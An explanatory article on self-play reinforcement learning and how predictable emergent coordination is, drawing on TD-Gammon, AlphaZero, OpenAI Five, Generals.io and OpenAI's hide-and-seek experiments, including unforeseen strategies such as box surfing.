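# Large-scale self-play reinforcement learning and the predictability of emergent coordination

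## Self-play, multi-agent training and what prediction would mean

Self-play trains a computer system with copies or earlier versions of itself as opponents or teammates. It is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, and it has produced programs that play chess and Go better than any human. When several copies act in the same world, self-play has also produced teamwork, tool use and traffic conventions that no engineer programmed. Researchers can sometimes predict the results of such training, but how much they can predict depends on which aspect of the results they consider.

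### Learning from reward

*A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) describes the standard loop in which a reinforcement learner, or agent, works. The agent observes the state of its environment and acts. The environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. A learning algorithm uses the reward to adjust the agent's policy, the rule that turns what the agent observes into an action. In all but the smallest problems, the policy is a neural network, and it usually gives a probability for each available action rather than a single choice.

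Training runs in episodes, for instance single games, each of which ends at a final state or a time limit. The agent's objective is the total reward over the episode, not the next reward alone. The usual measure is the discounted return,

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and the discount rate γ a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its face value; with γ at 0.9 it counts for almost nothing. Whoever sets γ therefore decides how far ahead it pays the agent to plan.

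A chess program that receives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss gets no direct information about which of its moves decided the game. This is the problem of credit assignment. One widely used way of handling it is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO first lets the current policy play and records the results. For each recorded action it estimates an advantage: the rewards that followed, minus what a second learned function had predicted from that position. It then changes the network so that actions with a positive advantage become more likely and disappointing ones less likely, going over the same batch of play several times. The danger is in going too far, because the records come from the old policy and become a poor guide once the new one differs much from it. So PPO limits the step.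 If r is the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, and A its advantage, the algorithm maximizes the average of

min( rA, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where "clip" holds r within the stated range. With ε at 0.2, an action that had probability 0.10 and turned out well adds nothing more to the objective once its probability passes 0.12. On seven simulated robot-control tasks, scaled so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this limit and −0.39 with no limit at all. A single task, on which the unlimited version did far worse than random, accounts for the negative sign.

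### When the other agents learn too

When several agents share an environment, the next state and each agent's reward depend on the joint action, which is the combination of all their actions. Game theorists call this a stochastic game. The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, so five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions.

A deeper difficulty is that the other agents change during training. Maisonhaute and colleagues illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors. If agent A always plays rock, agent B's best reply is paper. Once A learns to move away from rock, paper is no longer the best reply, although the rules are the same and B observes nothing different. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out that an agent's expected return can rise or fall while its own policy stays the same, because the others have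 updated theirs. The usual convergence proofs for a single learner no longer apply, because they assume that the environment's behaviour stays fixed. Practitioners often run single-agent algorithms anyway, with each agent treating the others as part of its environment. *A Survey and Critique of Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hernandez-Leal, Kartal and Taylor, 2018) reports that this approach often achieves good results despite the missing guarantees.

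Self-play keeps the moving target but makes it move at a convenient pace. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, attributes much of self-play's speed to this, because a beginner starts against a beginner and meets harder problems only as it becomes able to solve them. Some authors use the term whenever all the agents run the same learning algorithm, even if each has its own network. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, adopt a narrower sense that requires copies or past versions of the learner itself. The narrower sense is more useful for questions about prediction because it fixes who the training partners are.

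Shared policies and team rewards are two further design choices that matter wherever agents cooperate. Under a shared policy, one network controls several agents, but each has its own observations and memory, so teammates can act differently at the same moment. A team reward gives every member the same reward for the team's result. It is easy to define, but it makes it hard to tell which agent's actions earned the reward. Maisonhaute and colleagues describe two agents gathering resources. One walks away from a resource just as the other collects one, the team scores +1, and the algorithm may reinforce the first agent's mistake. Such accidents can average out only over many episodes.

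Emergent coordination is joint behaviour that improves a group's result and that nobody programmed or specifically rewarded. For example, passing counts as emergent if simulated footballers learn it while being rewarded only for goals, but not if they earn a bonus for each pass.

### Three kinds of game

The kind of coordination to expect depends first on how the agents' interests relate. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Rock-paper-scissors is a simple example. Each entry in its payoff matrix is the payoff to the player choosing the row, and the other player receives the negative of that amount.

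| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move a third of the time. Every move loses to another, and Zhang and colleagues call games with such cycles non-transitive, meaning that their strategies can't be consistently ranked from worst to best.

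In a common-reward game all players receive the same payoff. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road can pass each other if both keep left or both keep right:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 |
| Right | 0 | 1 |

Both-left and both-right are Nash equilibria of equal value, and nothing in the table favours either. Each is a convention, meaning one of several equally good ways to coordinate, which works only if everyone follows it.

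Mixed-motive games combine shared and conflicting interests. The classic example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two suspects separately choose whether to confess or to lie. In the version that Zhang and colleagues use, with years in prison as negative payoffs and the row player's first, it runs:

| | Confess | Lie |
|---|---|---|
| Confess | −7, −7 | −1, −8 |
| Lie | −8, −1 | −2, −2 |

Confessing saves a prisoner one year whatever the other does. In the only equilibrium, therefore, both confess and serve seven years each, although they would have served two each if both had lied. A team reward would change the game. If each prisoner's payoff were the pair's total, that total would be 14 years if both confessed, 9 if one did and 4 if neither did, so lying would be the better choice whatever the other did. The behavior of learning agents also depends on how rewards are set. Hernandez-Leal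 and colleagues describe an early experiment in which Tampuu and co-workers trained two agents on the video game Pong and obtained competitive or cooperative play by changing the rewards. Team contests combine competition and cooperation. In Dota 2, the video game that OpenAI Five learned, two teams play a zero-sum game against each other while teammates win or lose together.

### From checkers to AlphaZero

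Self-play is older than most of these terms. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) reported a program that learned to play better than its author in eight or ten hours of machine time, given the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features that might matter. During self-play, one version of the program adjusted how it scored positions after each move, while the opposing version kept the same scoring for the whole game.

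*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes TD-Gammon, a neural network for backgammon that chose the moves for both sides from the start of training, when its weights were random. Its early games could last thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in human play. A later version lost to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by one point over forty games.

Plaat remarks that progress from there was not linear. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had learned partly from human games, while its successor, AlphaGo Zero, relied on self-play alone. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) then applied one algorithm, AlphaZero, to chess, shogi and Go, giving it no knowledge of the games beyond their rules. In chess, it overtook Stockfish, a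 champion program, after four hours of training on some 5,000 specialized processors, and once fully trained it played Stockfish 100 times without losing. The two closely related programs used different training opponents. AlphaGo Zero generated its training games with its best version so far, which a new version replaced only if it won by a set margin, whereas AlphaZero always used its latest version.

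### Four questions about prediction

Whether self-play is predictable depends on at least four questions: how strong the system will be, when a given skill will appear, which strategy or convention the system will adopt, and how it will behave with partners or opponents unlike itself. TD-Gammon offers some evidence on each, although Tesauro did not divide the problem this way.

Playing strength followed the most regular pattern, which makes it tempting to extrapolate. Tesauro's networks played better when they were larger and trained on more games. The best network that saw only the raw board had 40 internal units and trained on 200,000 games, and it matched a program that Tesauro had earlier trained on expert games. Silver and colleagues plotted the rise in AlphaZero's Elo rating, which is computed from game results, over 700,000 training steps.

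TD-Gammon learned elementary tactics, such as hitting exposed enemy checkers and protecting its own, within a few thousand games, while subtler ideas took several tens of thousands. Tesauro's plausible explanation was that the early skills need only a sum of separate judgements, such as "exposed checkers are bad", and a network tends to learn such sums before it learns judgements that depend on context. For example, holding a certain point on the board is an asset early in the game but can be a liability near the end. However, Tesauro worked this out by examining completed training, and his explanation gives only a rough order, not the number of games each skill takes to learn.

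TD-Gammon's choice of strategy was surprising. For about thirty years, nearly all backgammon experts had played three particular opening rolls by slotting, a risky advance, but TD-Gammon preferred to split its two rearmost checkers. Top players tried the move and won with it, and by 1995 slotting had virtually disappeared from tournaments. No one could have predicted this from a curve of playing strength, even an exact one. AlphaZero independently discovered the twelve most common human chess openings, and how often it played each one also changed during training.

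Tesauro could offer mainly a warning about unfamiliar opponents. Dice force a backgammon program into varied positions. In a game without dice, a program that plays only itself may explore a narrow range of play and settle on "some horrible strategy" that gives consistent results only because it never faces another opponent. Researchers had already found such problems in checkers and Go.

The small games above show why a good answer to one of these questions need not answer another. Suppose two laboratories each train a pair of drivers on the narrow-road game, and both correctly forecast that their pair will end up scoring 1 at every meeting. Neither can tell from this whether its drivers will keep left or right, because both conventions score the same. At best, a forecaster can say that many runs should divide about evenly between the two, which doesn't help predict the next run. If one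 laboratory's drivers keep left and the other's keep right, a driver from each will score 0 together. The training scores would not reveal this mismatch, but it would show up in cross-play, a test that pairs agents from separate training runs.

In any symmetric zero-sum game, a policy that plays a copy of itself averages exactly zero, so this score doesn't show how badly other opponents could beat it. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the equilibrium policy and a policy that always plays rock both average zero against themselves, but the second loses every round to an opponent that always plays paper. Ratings from games against earlier versions are more informative, but they too cover only the opponents in the sample.

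Predicting strength is also different from predicting when skills will appear, in this case because a rating combines many skills. If a hundred small skills each arrive abruptly at scattered moments, the rating can still climb smoothly, and an analyst who extrapolates it well won't know which skill comes next. Knowing the outcome of training isn't enough to predict the timing either. The payoff table of the Prisoner's Dilemma is enough to identify its single equilibrium, but not to determine how many episodes two learners would need to reach it.

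Predictability also depends on the timing of the forecast. Before training, the forecaster knows only the rules, the reward, the network design and the computing budget. During training, the forecaster can also use data from the run. The left-or-right question is hopeless before the first episode but easy once nine in ten meetings take place on the left. Any claim that an outcome is unpredictable therefore has to specify how much of the run the forecaster has seen.

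## Training at large scale: the OpenAI Five system

Between June 2018 and April 2019, OpenAI trained five copies of one neural network to play the video game Dota 2 as a team. The system, OpenAI Five, became the first AI to beat the world champions of an esports game. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman et al., 2019) describes how the system worked and much of what went wrong, so it gives a fairly good picture of what the engineers could and could not foresee.

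### The game and its restrictions

In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a square map. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the other base. Weak soldiers called creeps, which no player controls, march towards each base along three paths called lanes. Heroes collect gold and experience by killing creeps and grow stronger over the game. Each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units. A game lasts about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five acted 7.5 times a second, so a game took about 20,000 steps, compared with about 80 moves in chess. At each step, the system received around 16,000 values for each hero and had, on average, between 8,000 and 80,000 actions to choose from.

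OpenAI simplified the game by limiting the system to 17 of the 117 heroes and leaving out items that let one player control several units at once. Hand-written scripts determined which items and abilities a hero acquired and in what order, which items it kept in reserve, and where the courier, a unit that delivers purchases, went. The network also received the game's data directly, so at every step it had information that a human player must click through several menus to find.

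### One cycle of training

Each of the five heroes was controlled by a copy of the same policy, which had about 159 million parameters. Most of the parameters were in an LSTM, a type of network that carries memory from one step to the next. Teammates share vision in Dota 2, so the copies received nearly the same observations. An extra input identified each copy's hero.

The learning algorithm was PPO, and four groups of machines ran it. Rollout workers ran the games on ordinary processors. At each step they sent observations to a pool of graphics processors (GPUs), the forward-pass machines, which ran the policy and returned its actions. After every 256 steps, or 34 seconds of play, a worker sent its records to the optimizers, a second pool of GPUs. Each optimizer calculated parameter changes from random samples of the recent play it had stored, and the pool applied the average of these changes.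 After every 32 updates, the optimizers sent a new version of the policy to a central store, the controller, and the forward-pass machines fetched it. At the peak, 1,536 optimizer GPUs processed almost three million time steps per update.

In 80 per cent of games the latest policy played itself, and in the rest it played an older version. The older opponents were a precaution against strategy collapse, in which a policy that needs to beat only its immediate predecessor forgets how to beat anyone else. This is the danger that cycles like rock-paper-scissors create. Each of the N stored versions had a quality score q, and the system chose version i with a probability pᵢ proportional to e^(qᵢ). Whenever the current policy beat version i, the score changed by

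qᵢ ← qᵢ − 0.01 / (N pᵢ)

and after a defeat it stayed the same. Versions that had become easy to beat therefore dropped out of the schedule, while the dangerous ones remained in it. Early in training only recent versions survived this selection. Later, many old ones did, which Berner and colleagues took as a sign that progress had slowed.

If the engineers had rewarded only wins, a reward would have come once in 20,000 steps, so they also rewarded events that experienced players consider good. Each hero earned 5 points for a win, 6 for destroying an enemy barracks and 0.006 for a unit of gold, and lost 1 point for dying. Because heroes grow powerful late in the game, the engineers multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes played, which reduced the value of a barracks to about 1.3 points after half an hour. They then subtracted the opposing team's average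 reward from each hero's own. In its first post on the system, OpenAI (2018) explained that this kept the agents from finding "positive-sum situations". Without the subtraction, two teams run by the same policy could both have scored well by, for example, leaving each other alone to collect gold. A setting called team spirit determined how far teammates shared their rewards.

With such detailed rewards, the teamwork may not have been emergent. In a small-scale test, Berner and colleagues trained a policy with rewards only for the result of the game. It learned much more slowly but still reached a TrueSkill rating of 155. On this scale, random play scores 0, a simple hand-written program scores about 100, and a player with a lead of 8.3 points wins about 80 per cent of games. After watching the policy's games, they judged that it played the opening less well but had learned to coordinate fights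 towards the end. At least some of the coordination therefore did not depend on rewards for intermediate events.

### Changing the network during training

The game's publisher kept releasing new versions and the engineers kept adding features, so about every two weeks the network no longer fitted its task. The engineers modified the trained network instead of starting again, a process they called surgery. To add a new observation, for instance, they added columns of zeros to the weight matrix W that processes the inputs, giving [W 0]. The enlarged network at first computed exactly the same actions as the old one, and training could then adjust the new weights wherever the added information helped.

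New actions were harder to add because they affected every player. A script had controlled buyback, which returns a dead hero to the game for gold. When the engineers gave the policy control of it, the policy initially used it worse than the script had. The policy's whole strategy then adapted to games in which both allies and enemies misused buyback, and its skill dropped. The engineers remedied this by introducing such changes in a small share of games and gradually raising the share.

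The team carried out more than twenty surgeries, the last major one to bring in a new version of the game eight days before the championship match. Berner and colleagues estimated, using a calculation they called naive, that restarting training after each surgery would have lengthened the project from ten months to forty.

### Results against people

OpenAI Five lost both its games against professionals in August 2018 at The International, the main annual Dota 2 tournament. On 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. By then it had played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota, and its training had used about 770 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI (2018) defines a petaflop/s-day as 10¹⁵ operations per second for one day, or about 10²⁰ operations.

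OpenAI (2019) attributed the change in results to eight times more training compute, and reported that the April version beat the August version in 99.9 per cent of games. That win rate does not isolate the effect of additional training, because the older version had to play under rules it had not trained on, as OpenAI acknowledged, and the engineers had doubled the size of the LSTM within days of the August defeats.

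From 18 to 21 April, OpenAI let the public play against the system, partly to find out whether anyone could beat it reliably. It won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4 per cent, and lost 42 games to 29 teams. Opponents abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, and excluding those, its win rate was 99.0 per cent. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reported that a single team won ten of the 42. According to ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2*, the team's winning streak relied on one strategy, split-pushing, in which players attack along separate lanes instead of fighting as a group. An average over thousands of opponents is therefore a poor measure of the risk from the few who find a weakness and can use it again.

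Visitors could also play alongside the system. OpenAI had assumed that mixed teams would need dedicated training, because the policy had only played with copies of itself as teammates, and was "very surprised" at how well they worked. But its evidence was mainly that testers enjoyed the experience and felt supported, not a measurement of how much weaker a team became when humans replaced some of the copies.

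### What made learning faster

Full-scale runs were too expensive to repeat, so Berner and colleagues tested design choices in smaller runs of about a week. Four runs with identical settings differed by only about 2 TrueSkill points. The growth of playing strength was therefore repeatable, at least in early training.

Increasing the batch, the amount of play behind each update, from 123,000 to 983,000 time steps cut the number of updates needed to reach a rating of 175 by a factor of about 2.5. Each update used eight times the data and roughly eight times the hardware, so the faster run cost about three times as much in total. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, explain why returns diminish. An update based on little data is mostly noise. More data averages the noise away, until the estimate is almost exact and further data adds nothing.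 Their model implies that the number of updates S needed to reach a given performance depends on the batch size B as

S = S_min × (1 + B_crit / B)

where S_min is the smallest number of updates possible and B_crit the critical batch size. Far below B_crit, doubling the batch almost halves the number of updates, while far above it the extra data is nearly wasted. McCandlish and colleagues could predict the largest useful batch to within an order of magnitude by measuring the noise, on tasks that ranged from image recognition to Dota 2. They also found that the noise grows as a model improves, which fits the larger speed-up that Berner and colleagues saw at higher ratings. Engineers can thus estimate how much hardware a run can use efficiently, even if they know nothing about the strategies it will produce.

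The quality of the data mattered more than the engineers had expected. At first, workers finished whole games before sending their records, which could be hours old and thousands of updates behind the current policy by the time they were sent. Updates based on these records were often useless or harmful. Even a delay of about eight versions, a few minutes in a run of many months, slowed learning considerably. Using each sample two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and with about six uses a run stalled below a rating of 75, worse than the hand-written program.

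OpenAI Five won more often when trained with a longer horizon, the time over which an agent takes rewards into account. Berner and colleagues calculate the horizon as H = T/(1 − γ), where T is the 0.133 seconds between steps and γ is the discount rate. They started from a skilled agent with a horizon of three minutes and continued training with longer ones. The win rate against the original agent kept rising up to the longest horizons they tried, six to twelve minutes, but by smaller and smaller amounts. OpenAI had expected a game as long as Dota 2 to require new kinds of algorithm, but found that an existing one was enough at sufficient scale.

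Another of OpenAI's forecasts was too optimistic. Training had hardly slowed when the engineers went from 5 to 18 heroes, and they expected the same for larger numbers. They then spent several weeks training with up to 25. The system's play with the new heroes reached about the 95th percentile of human players but improved too slowly to reach professional level before the match against OG, so OpenAI went back to 17. In one of the later small-scale tests, a pool of 80 heroes slowed early training by only about a fifth. Berner and colleagues warned that the slowdown might be worse later in training, and the attempt with 25 heroes is a reason to take that warning seriously.

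### Rerun and the meaning of a compute total

After the public games, OpenAI trained a second agent from scratch using the final versions of the game and the network, and most of the final settings. Training this agent, called Rerun, took about two months and 150 petaflop/s-days of compute, a fifth of the original total. Rerun won over 98 per cent of its games against the final OpenAI Five and was still improving when the engineers stopped training.

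*AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, OpenAI's 2018 analysis of trends in computing, treats the compute used to train a single model as the number most likely to track how powerful the best models are. Rerun shows that this relationship can be loose even when the game, the algorithm and the laboratory are the same. Part of the original 770 petaflop/s-days went into learning older versions of the game and trying settings that the engineers later dropped. Repeated surgery also seems to have done lasting harm, since the original agent levelled off at a lower skill than Rerun reached.

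Both totals also omit the machines that played the games. They count only the optimizers, which made up about 30 per cent of the running cost. Rerun's figure also excludes the compute used to find the settings that made it efficient. It is a fair estimate of the compute needed to repeat a known result, but a team attempting something new should expect to use an amount closer to the first total. More training made the agent stronger within one unchanged set-up, but an observer could not have predicted from compute totals alone which of two agents from different set-ups would win.

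The two runs were trained separately but came to much the same judgement of who was ahead in the first game against OG. The network had an additional output that estimated its chance of winning. When Berner and colleagues had successive versions of Rerun follow a recording of that game, the versions' estimates approached those of the agent that had played it.

The order of events could matter, however. The engineers added an item called Divine Rapier in the fifth month of the original run, and it caused no trouble. In Rerun it was available from the beginning, and once the agents started to use it, their rating fell. A hero who dies drops the item, and an enemy can pick it up. Berner and colleagues suspect that this made rewards too erratic to learn from, and that the problem did not occur in the original run because its heroes already shared all their rewards when the item was added.

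### How the playing style changed

In the first games the heroes wandered about the map. Within hours they began keeping to lanes and collecting gold, and within days they were moving between lanes to gain a local advantage. Later, all five heroes attacked together. By June 2018 the system also gave its supporting heroes unusually large amounts of early gold and experience, which made the team strong sooner. It relied on big group fights, winning quickly if they succeeded and losing slowly if an opponent avoided them.

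With further training, OpenAI Five played more like humans. It concentrated resources on its strongest heroes, and when behind it avoided fights and gathered gold. The final agent still moved heroes across the map more often than people do, attacked with badly wounded heroes when the risk was worth taking, and was quicker to use items and abilities that human players tend to save. These descriptions are based mostly on human players' comments, and Berner and colleagues caution that style is hard to analyse rigorously and probably reflects the rewards they chose.

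The engineers could identify the causes of some behaviours afterwards. In early matches each hero had its own invulnerable courier, which the normal rules don't allow. According to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), the couriers brought a constant supply of healing items, so heroes never had to retreat, and the system became known for its relentless attacking as a result. The agents also learned to stay together in a single lane, which won fights but gave up the gold in the other two. To break this habit, the engineers penalised agents for leaving their assigned lanes, but a later test suggested that the penalties had helped little.

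Creep blocking, which means getting in the way of one's own creeps to delay them, also appeared by accident. OpenAI had used a special reward to teach it to an earlier one-against-one agent. A team member then left a two-against-two model training during a vacation and came back to find that it had learned the technique without one.

### Superhuman play on four GPUs

By 2026 a small university group could train a superhuman agent in a week for Generals.io, a simpler strategy game than Dota 2. Two players expand their territory and armies on a grid of up to 23 by 23 cells, seeing only the cells next to their own, and the first to capture the other's base wins. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a network of 15 million parameters trained for seven days on four GPUs. Over two months on the public one-against-one ladder,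 the agent finished first in all ten weekly rankings and won 82.5 per cent of 1,147 rated games. Its records against the two highest-rated humans were 189–67 and 32–18.

The training method is simpler than OpenAI's. The current policy always plays against itself, and the only reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Since a random policy hardly ever finds a distant base, training begins with the two bases two to six cells apart. The distance increases to the next stage once the policy wins at least 60 per cent of its games against an opponent that moves at random.

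Straka and colleagues tested which other techniques mattered, including playing with a running average of the parameters over roughly the last thousand rounds of training rather than the latest ones. After the first few thousand rounds, the averaged policy was stronger in every comparison, by 65 Elo points on average. They suggest that it retains ways to counter opponents that the current policy no longer meets. OpenAI used older opponents for the same purpose.

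The second technique was to train on only the quarter of recorded moves with the largest advantages, positive or negative. Many positions in an already decided game add almost nothing to training, and skipping them roughly halved the time per round. After 24 hours, runs that kept a quarter, half or three quarters of the moves were on average 150 to 250 Elo points ahead of runs that used all of them. The difference was small after the same number of games, so most of the gain came from fitting more games into the day.

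Extra rewards for land and army size gave an early lead of about 150 points, which had shrunk to about 90 after 48 hours. The three schedules tested for lowering the learning rate gave similar results.

These tests also show that the timing of progress can vary even between runs with the same settings. Five runs kept a quarter of the moves and differed only in their random starting point. Three improved early, while the other two plateaued for about 16 and 20 hours of their 24-hour runs before improving.

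Rerun's optimizers alone occupied 512 GPUs for about two months, around a thousand times as many GPU-days as the Generals.io agent needed. Better methods explain only part of the difference. The Generals.io agent also trained on newer, faster chips, and its game is much smaller and faster to simulate. Straka and colleagues wrote a version of Generals.io that runs over 40 million turns a second on one GPU, whereas OpenAI needed tens of thousands of processors to run Dota 2.

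The board game Stratego allows a closer comparison because the game stayed the same. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, trained an agent for a few thousand dollars that beat the most decorated human player with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws. An earlier industrial project had spent millions of dollars on computation without surpassing the best humans. Sokota and colleagues credit a fast simulator and a method that learns more from each game. The method makes large, strongly restrained changes to the policy early in training and smaller, less restrained ones later.

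It is less certain how far these reductions in compute extend to teamwork. The Generals.io simulator supports two-against-two games, but Straka and colleagues have not yet trained agents for them. Sokota and colleagues, however, applied their method to Hanabi, a card game in which all players cooperate, and set a new two-player record with about a hundredth of the compute used for the previous record.

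## How competition produces a sequence of new strategies

OpenAI Five's playing style changed several times during training, but Dota 2 is so complicated that observers could rarely tell why. The causes are easier to follow in a hide-and-seek game that OpenAI also used for self-play. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) describes how two teams went through six stages, in which most new strategies were responses to what the other team had just learned. In such a sequence, called an autocurriculum, learning agents create new problems for one another as they adapt, so nobody has to design a series of training tasks.

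### The game

One to three hiders and one to three seekers move around a simulated space with randomly placed walls, three to nine boxes and two ramps. Agents can grab objects in front of them and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. A game lasts 240 time steps. For the first 96, the seekers cannot move and nobody receives a reward, which gives the hiders time to prepare. At each of the remaining 144 steps, every hider receives +1 if no seeker can see any hider and −1 otherwise, and every seeker receives the opposite. Agents also lose 10 points for straying too far from the play area, but no part of the reward depends directly on the boxes or ramps.

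Baker and colleagues trained the agents with PPO and a shared policy. During training, the function that predicted future rewards had access to the whole scene, including objects an agent couldn't see.

### How a useless action becomes worth learning

A calculation with invented timings shows why a ramp is useless at first. Suppose a seeker needs 10 steps to spot hiders in the open. It scores −10 for those steps and +134 for the rest, a total of 124. If it first spends 60 steps moving a ramp, it scores −60 + 84, or 24. Moving the ramp lowers its score by 100 points, so PPO makes the action less likely.

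Now suppose the hiders have learned to seal themselves inside a fort. A seeker without a ramp sees nobody and scores −144, while a seeker that takes 60 steps to bring a ramp and climb in still scores 24. Using the ramp now adds 168 points to the seeker's score, although neither the ramp nor the rules have changed. If a seeker happens to climb in, PPO will make the actions that led there more likely. As ramp use spreads, the hiders' reward falls, and they start to gain from actions that were pointless before, such as moving ramps out of reach.

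An incentive can exist long before any agent acts on it. A seeker has to grab a ramp, drag it to the right wall and climb over before training has any success to reinforce, and an agent that acts largely at random rarely takes these steps in order. This helps explain why the stages in hide-and-seek were so far apart.

| Stage | What the agents learned | Approximate episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Chasing | Seekers chase, hiders run away | From the start |
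| Forts | Hiders push boxes together or against walls and lock them | 25 million |
| Ramps | Seekers use ramps to get into the forts | 100 million |
| Ramp defence | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there | 110 million |
| Box surfing | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the fort | 380 million |
| Surf defence | Hiders lock all the boxes before building | After box surfing |

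Box surfing works because of a quirk in the simulator. An agent can push itself along even when it isn't touching the ground, so if it grabs a box while standing on it, the box moves too.

The hiders also learned to divide the work. They often brought separate boxes to the building site. Teams of two locked 25 per cent more boxes than a single hider did, and teams of three locked 36 per cent more.

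### What the sequence depended on

The agents went through these stages only under certain training conditions. Baker and colleagues varied the batch size and measured how long the agents took to learn ramp defence. With the standard batch of 64,000 short sequences of play, the agents took 132.3 million episodes and 34 hours. That is about a fifth more episodes than in the table, so the timings are only rough even for one set-up. Larger batches took less time, and a batch of 32,000 needed about as many episodes as the standard batch. Runs with batches of 16,000 and 8,000 never converged.

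McCandlish and colleagues' formula for batch size would not have predicted this failure, because it has no threshold below which learning stops. Rare successes with a ramp may get lost in the noise of a small batch, but Baker and colleagues did not test this explanation.

When the prediction function could use only what the agent itself observed, agents trained with the same computing budget never progressed beyond using ramps.

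Agents generally reached fewer stages when games varied less. With random walls, they reached all six even when each team had one member and every game had seven boxes of fixed shapes. Without walls, teams of varying size reached four stages and one-member teams reached only two. In some of these one-member set-ups, the hiders ran around using boxes as movable shields instead of building forts. The effect depended on which features varied, so an engineer who knew only that the training was "randomized" could not have predicted how many stages the agents would reach.

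### Repeatable once seen, but not foreseen

The six stages appeared in the same order in all three main training runs, which differed only in their random starting point. They also appeared when each agent had its own network, although training took more episodes.

Three runs are very few. If one run in five followed a different order, all three would still follow the usual order about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Even if 63 per cent of runs followed a different order, all three would follow the usual one about 5 per cent of the time. The researchers would have needed 59 matching runs to show with 95 per cent confidence that no more than 5 per cent of runs follow a different order.

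Most of the strategies are useful only after another has appeared. Hiders have no reason to guard ramps that nobody uses, and seekers have little reason to surf on boxes while they can still move the ramps. A forecaster with a list of the six strategies could therefore have worked out most of their order, but making the list would have been harder.

Even Baker and colleagues, who designed the game, did not predict box surfing. They had expected ramp defence to be the last stage because it seemed to take away the seekers' only tool. Their own simulator contained the movement rule that made box surfing possible, but people can know a rule without foreseeing everything agents can do with it.

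The researchers were wrong again about a variant in which the seekers earned points for collecting food and the hiders lost the same number. They expected the hiders to build a large fort around as much of the food as possible. Instead, after about 70 billion samples of play, the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner before the seekers could move and walled them in with boxes. The strategy reappeared with small variations when the researchers changed a penalty for hiders who stood near the walls. It took half as much training to appear without the penalty, and twice as much when the penalty applied throughout the game.

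Small changes to the rules could also change which strategy emerged. In another variant, hiders could eat food that kept reappearing somewhere in a central square. When the square was a sixth as wide as the play area, they learned to build a fort around the whole square after 15 billion samples. When it was a fifth as wide, this took 45 billion. When it was a quarter as wide, they ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves, although the results from the two smaller squares suggested that they would build the large fort after more training.

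A less specific forecast might have been more accurate. In a simpler version of the main game, agents could not lock ramps, so the hiders dragged the ramp into their room before blocking the doors. The prediction that hiders would keep ramps away from seekers holds in both versions, but they put the ramps in different places, so a prediction of the location would fail in one of them.

Later work provides only weak confirmation. Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023), in *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*, trained flying agents and reported chasing and fort building. But they rewarded hiders for closing off doors and windows and made the task harder in four planned steps, so their forts were not emergent in the sense used here. They also compared their 2.3 million time steps with OpenAI's 25 million episodes, which are different units because each episode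 contains 240 steps.

*AgentGarten* (2026) describes a version with one hider and one seeker, both controlled by a pretrained model. The agents wrote down lessons after each round of five games and consulted them in later rounds. Hiders built shelters by the fourth round and seekers used ramps by the tenth, the same order as in OpenAI's 2019 experiment. *AgentGarten* warns against treating this as a measure of learning efficiency, because the agents started with knowledge of what ramps and walls were for. The model's training data may also have included descriptions of OpenAI's experiment, in which case the matching order is not independent evidence.

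*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of such surprises, mostly from the researchers involved. Because the cases were chosen for being unexpected, they cannot be used to estimate how often designers guess correctly. In one account, David Silver of DeepMind recalls that AlphaGo Zero rediscovered the standard corner openings of human Go during its 40 days of training, then dropped some of them in favour of its own.

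### Noticing a new strategy during training

Detecting a new strategy during training is easier than predicting it, but reward and skill ratings can miss it. In OpenAI's experiment, the hiders' reward kept falling after they had learned surf defence, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock every box. Ratings such as Elo combine many skills, so they cannot isolate a new one.

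Baker and colleagues tracked how far boxes and ramps moved and how many the agents locked. These numbers shifted at many of the stages in the sequence of strategies. But they had to decide which objects to track, and they point out that such measures will become difficult and costly to design in larger environments.

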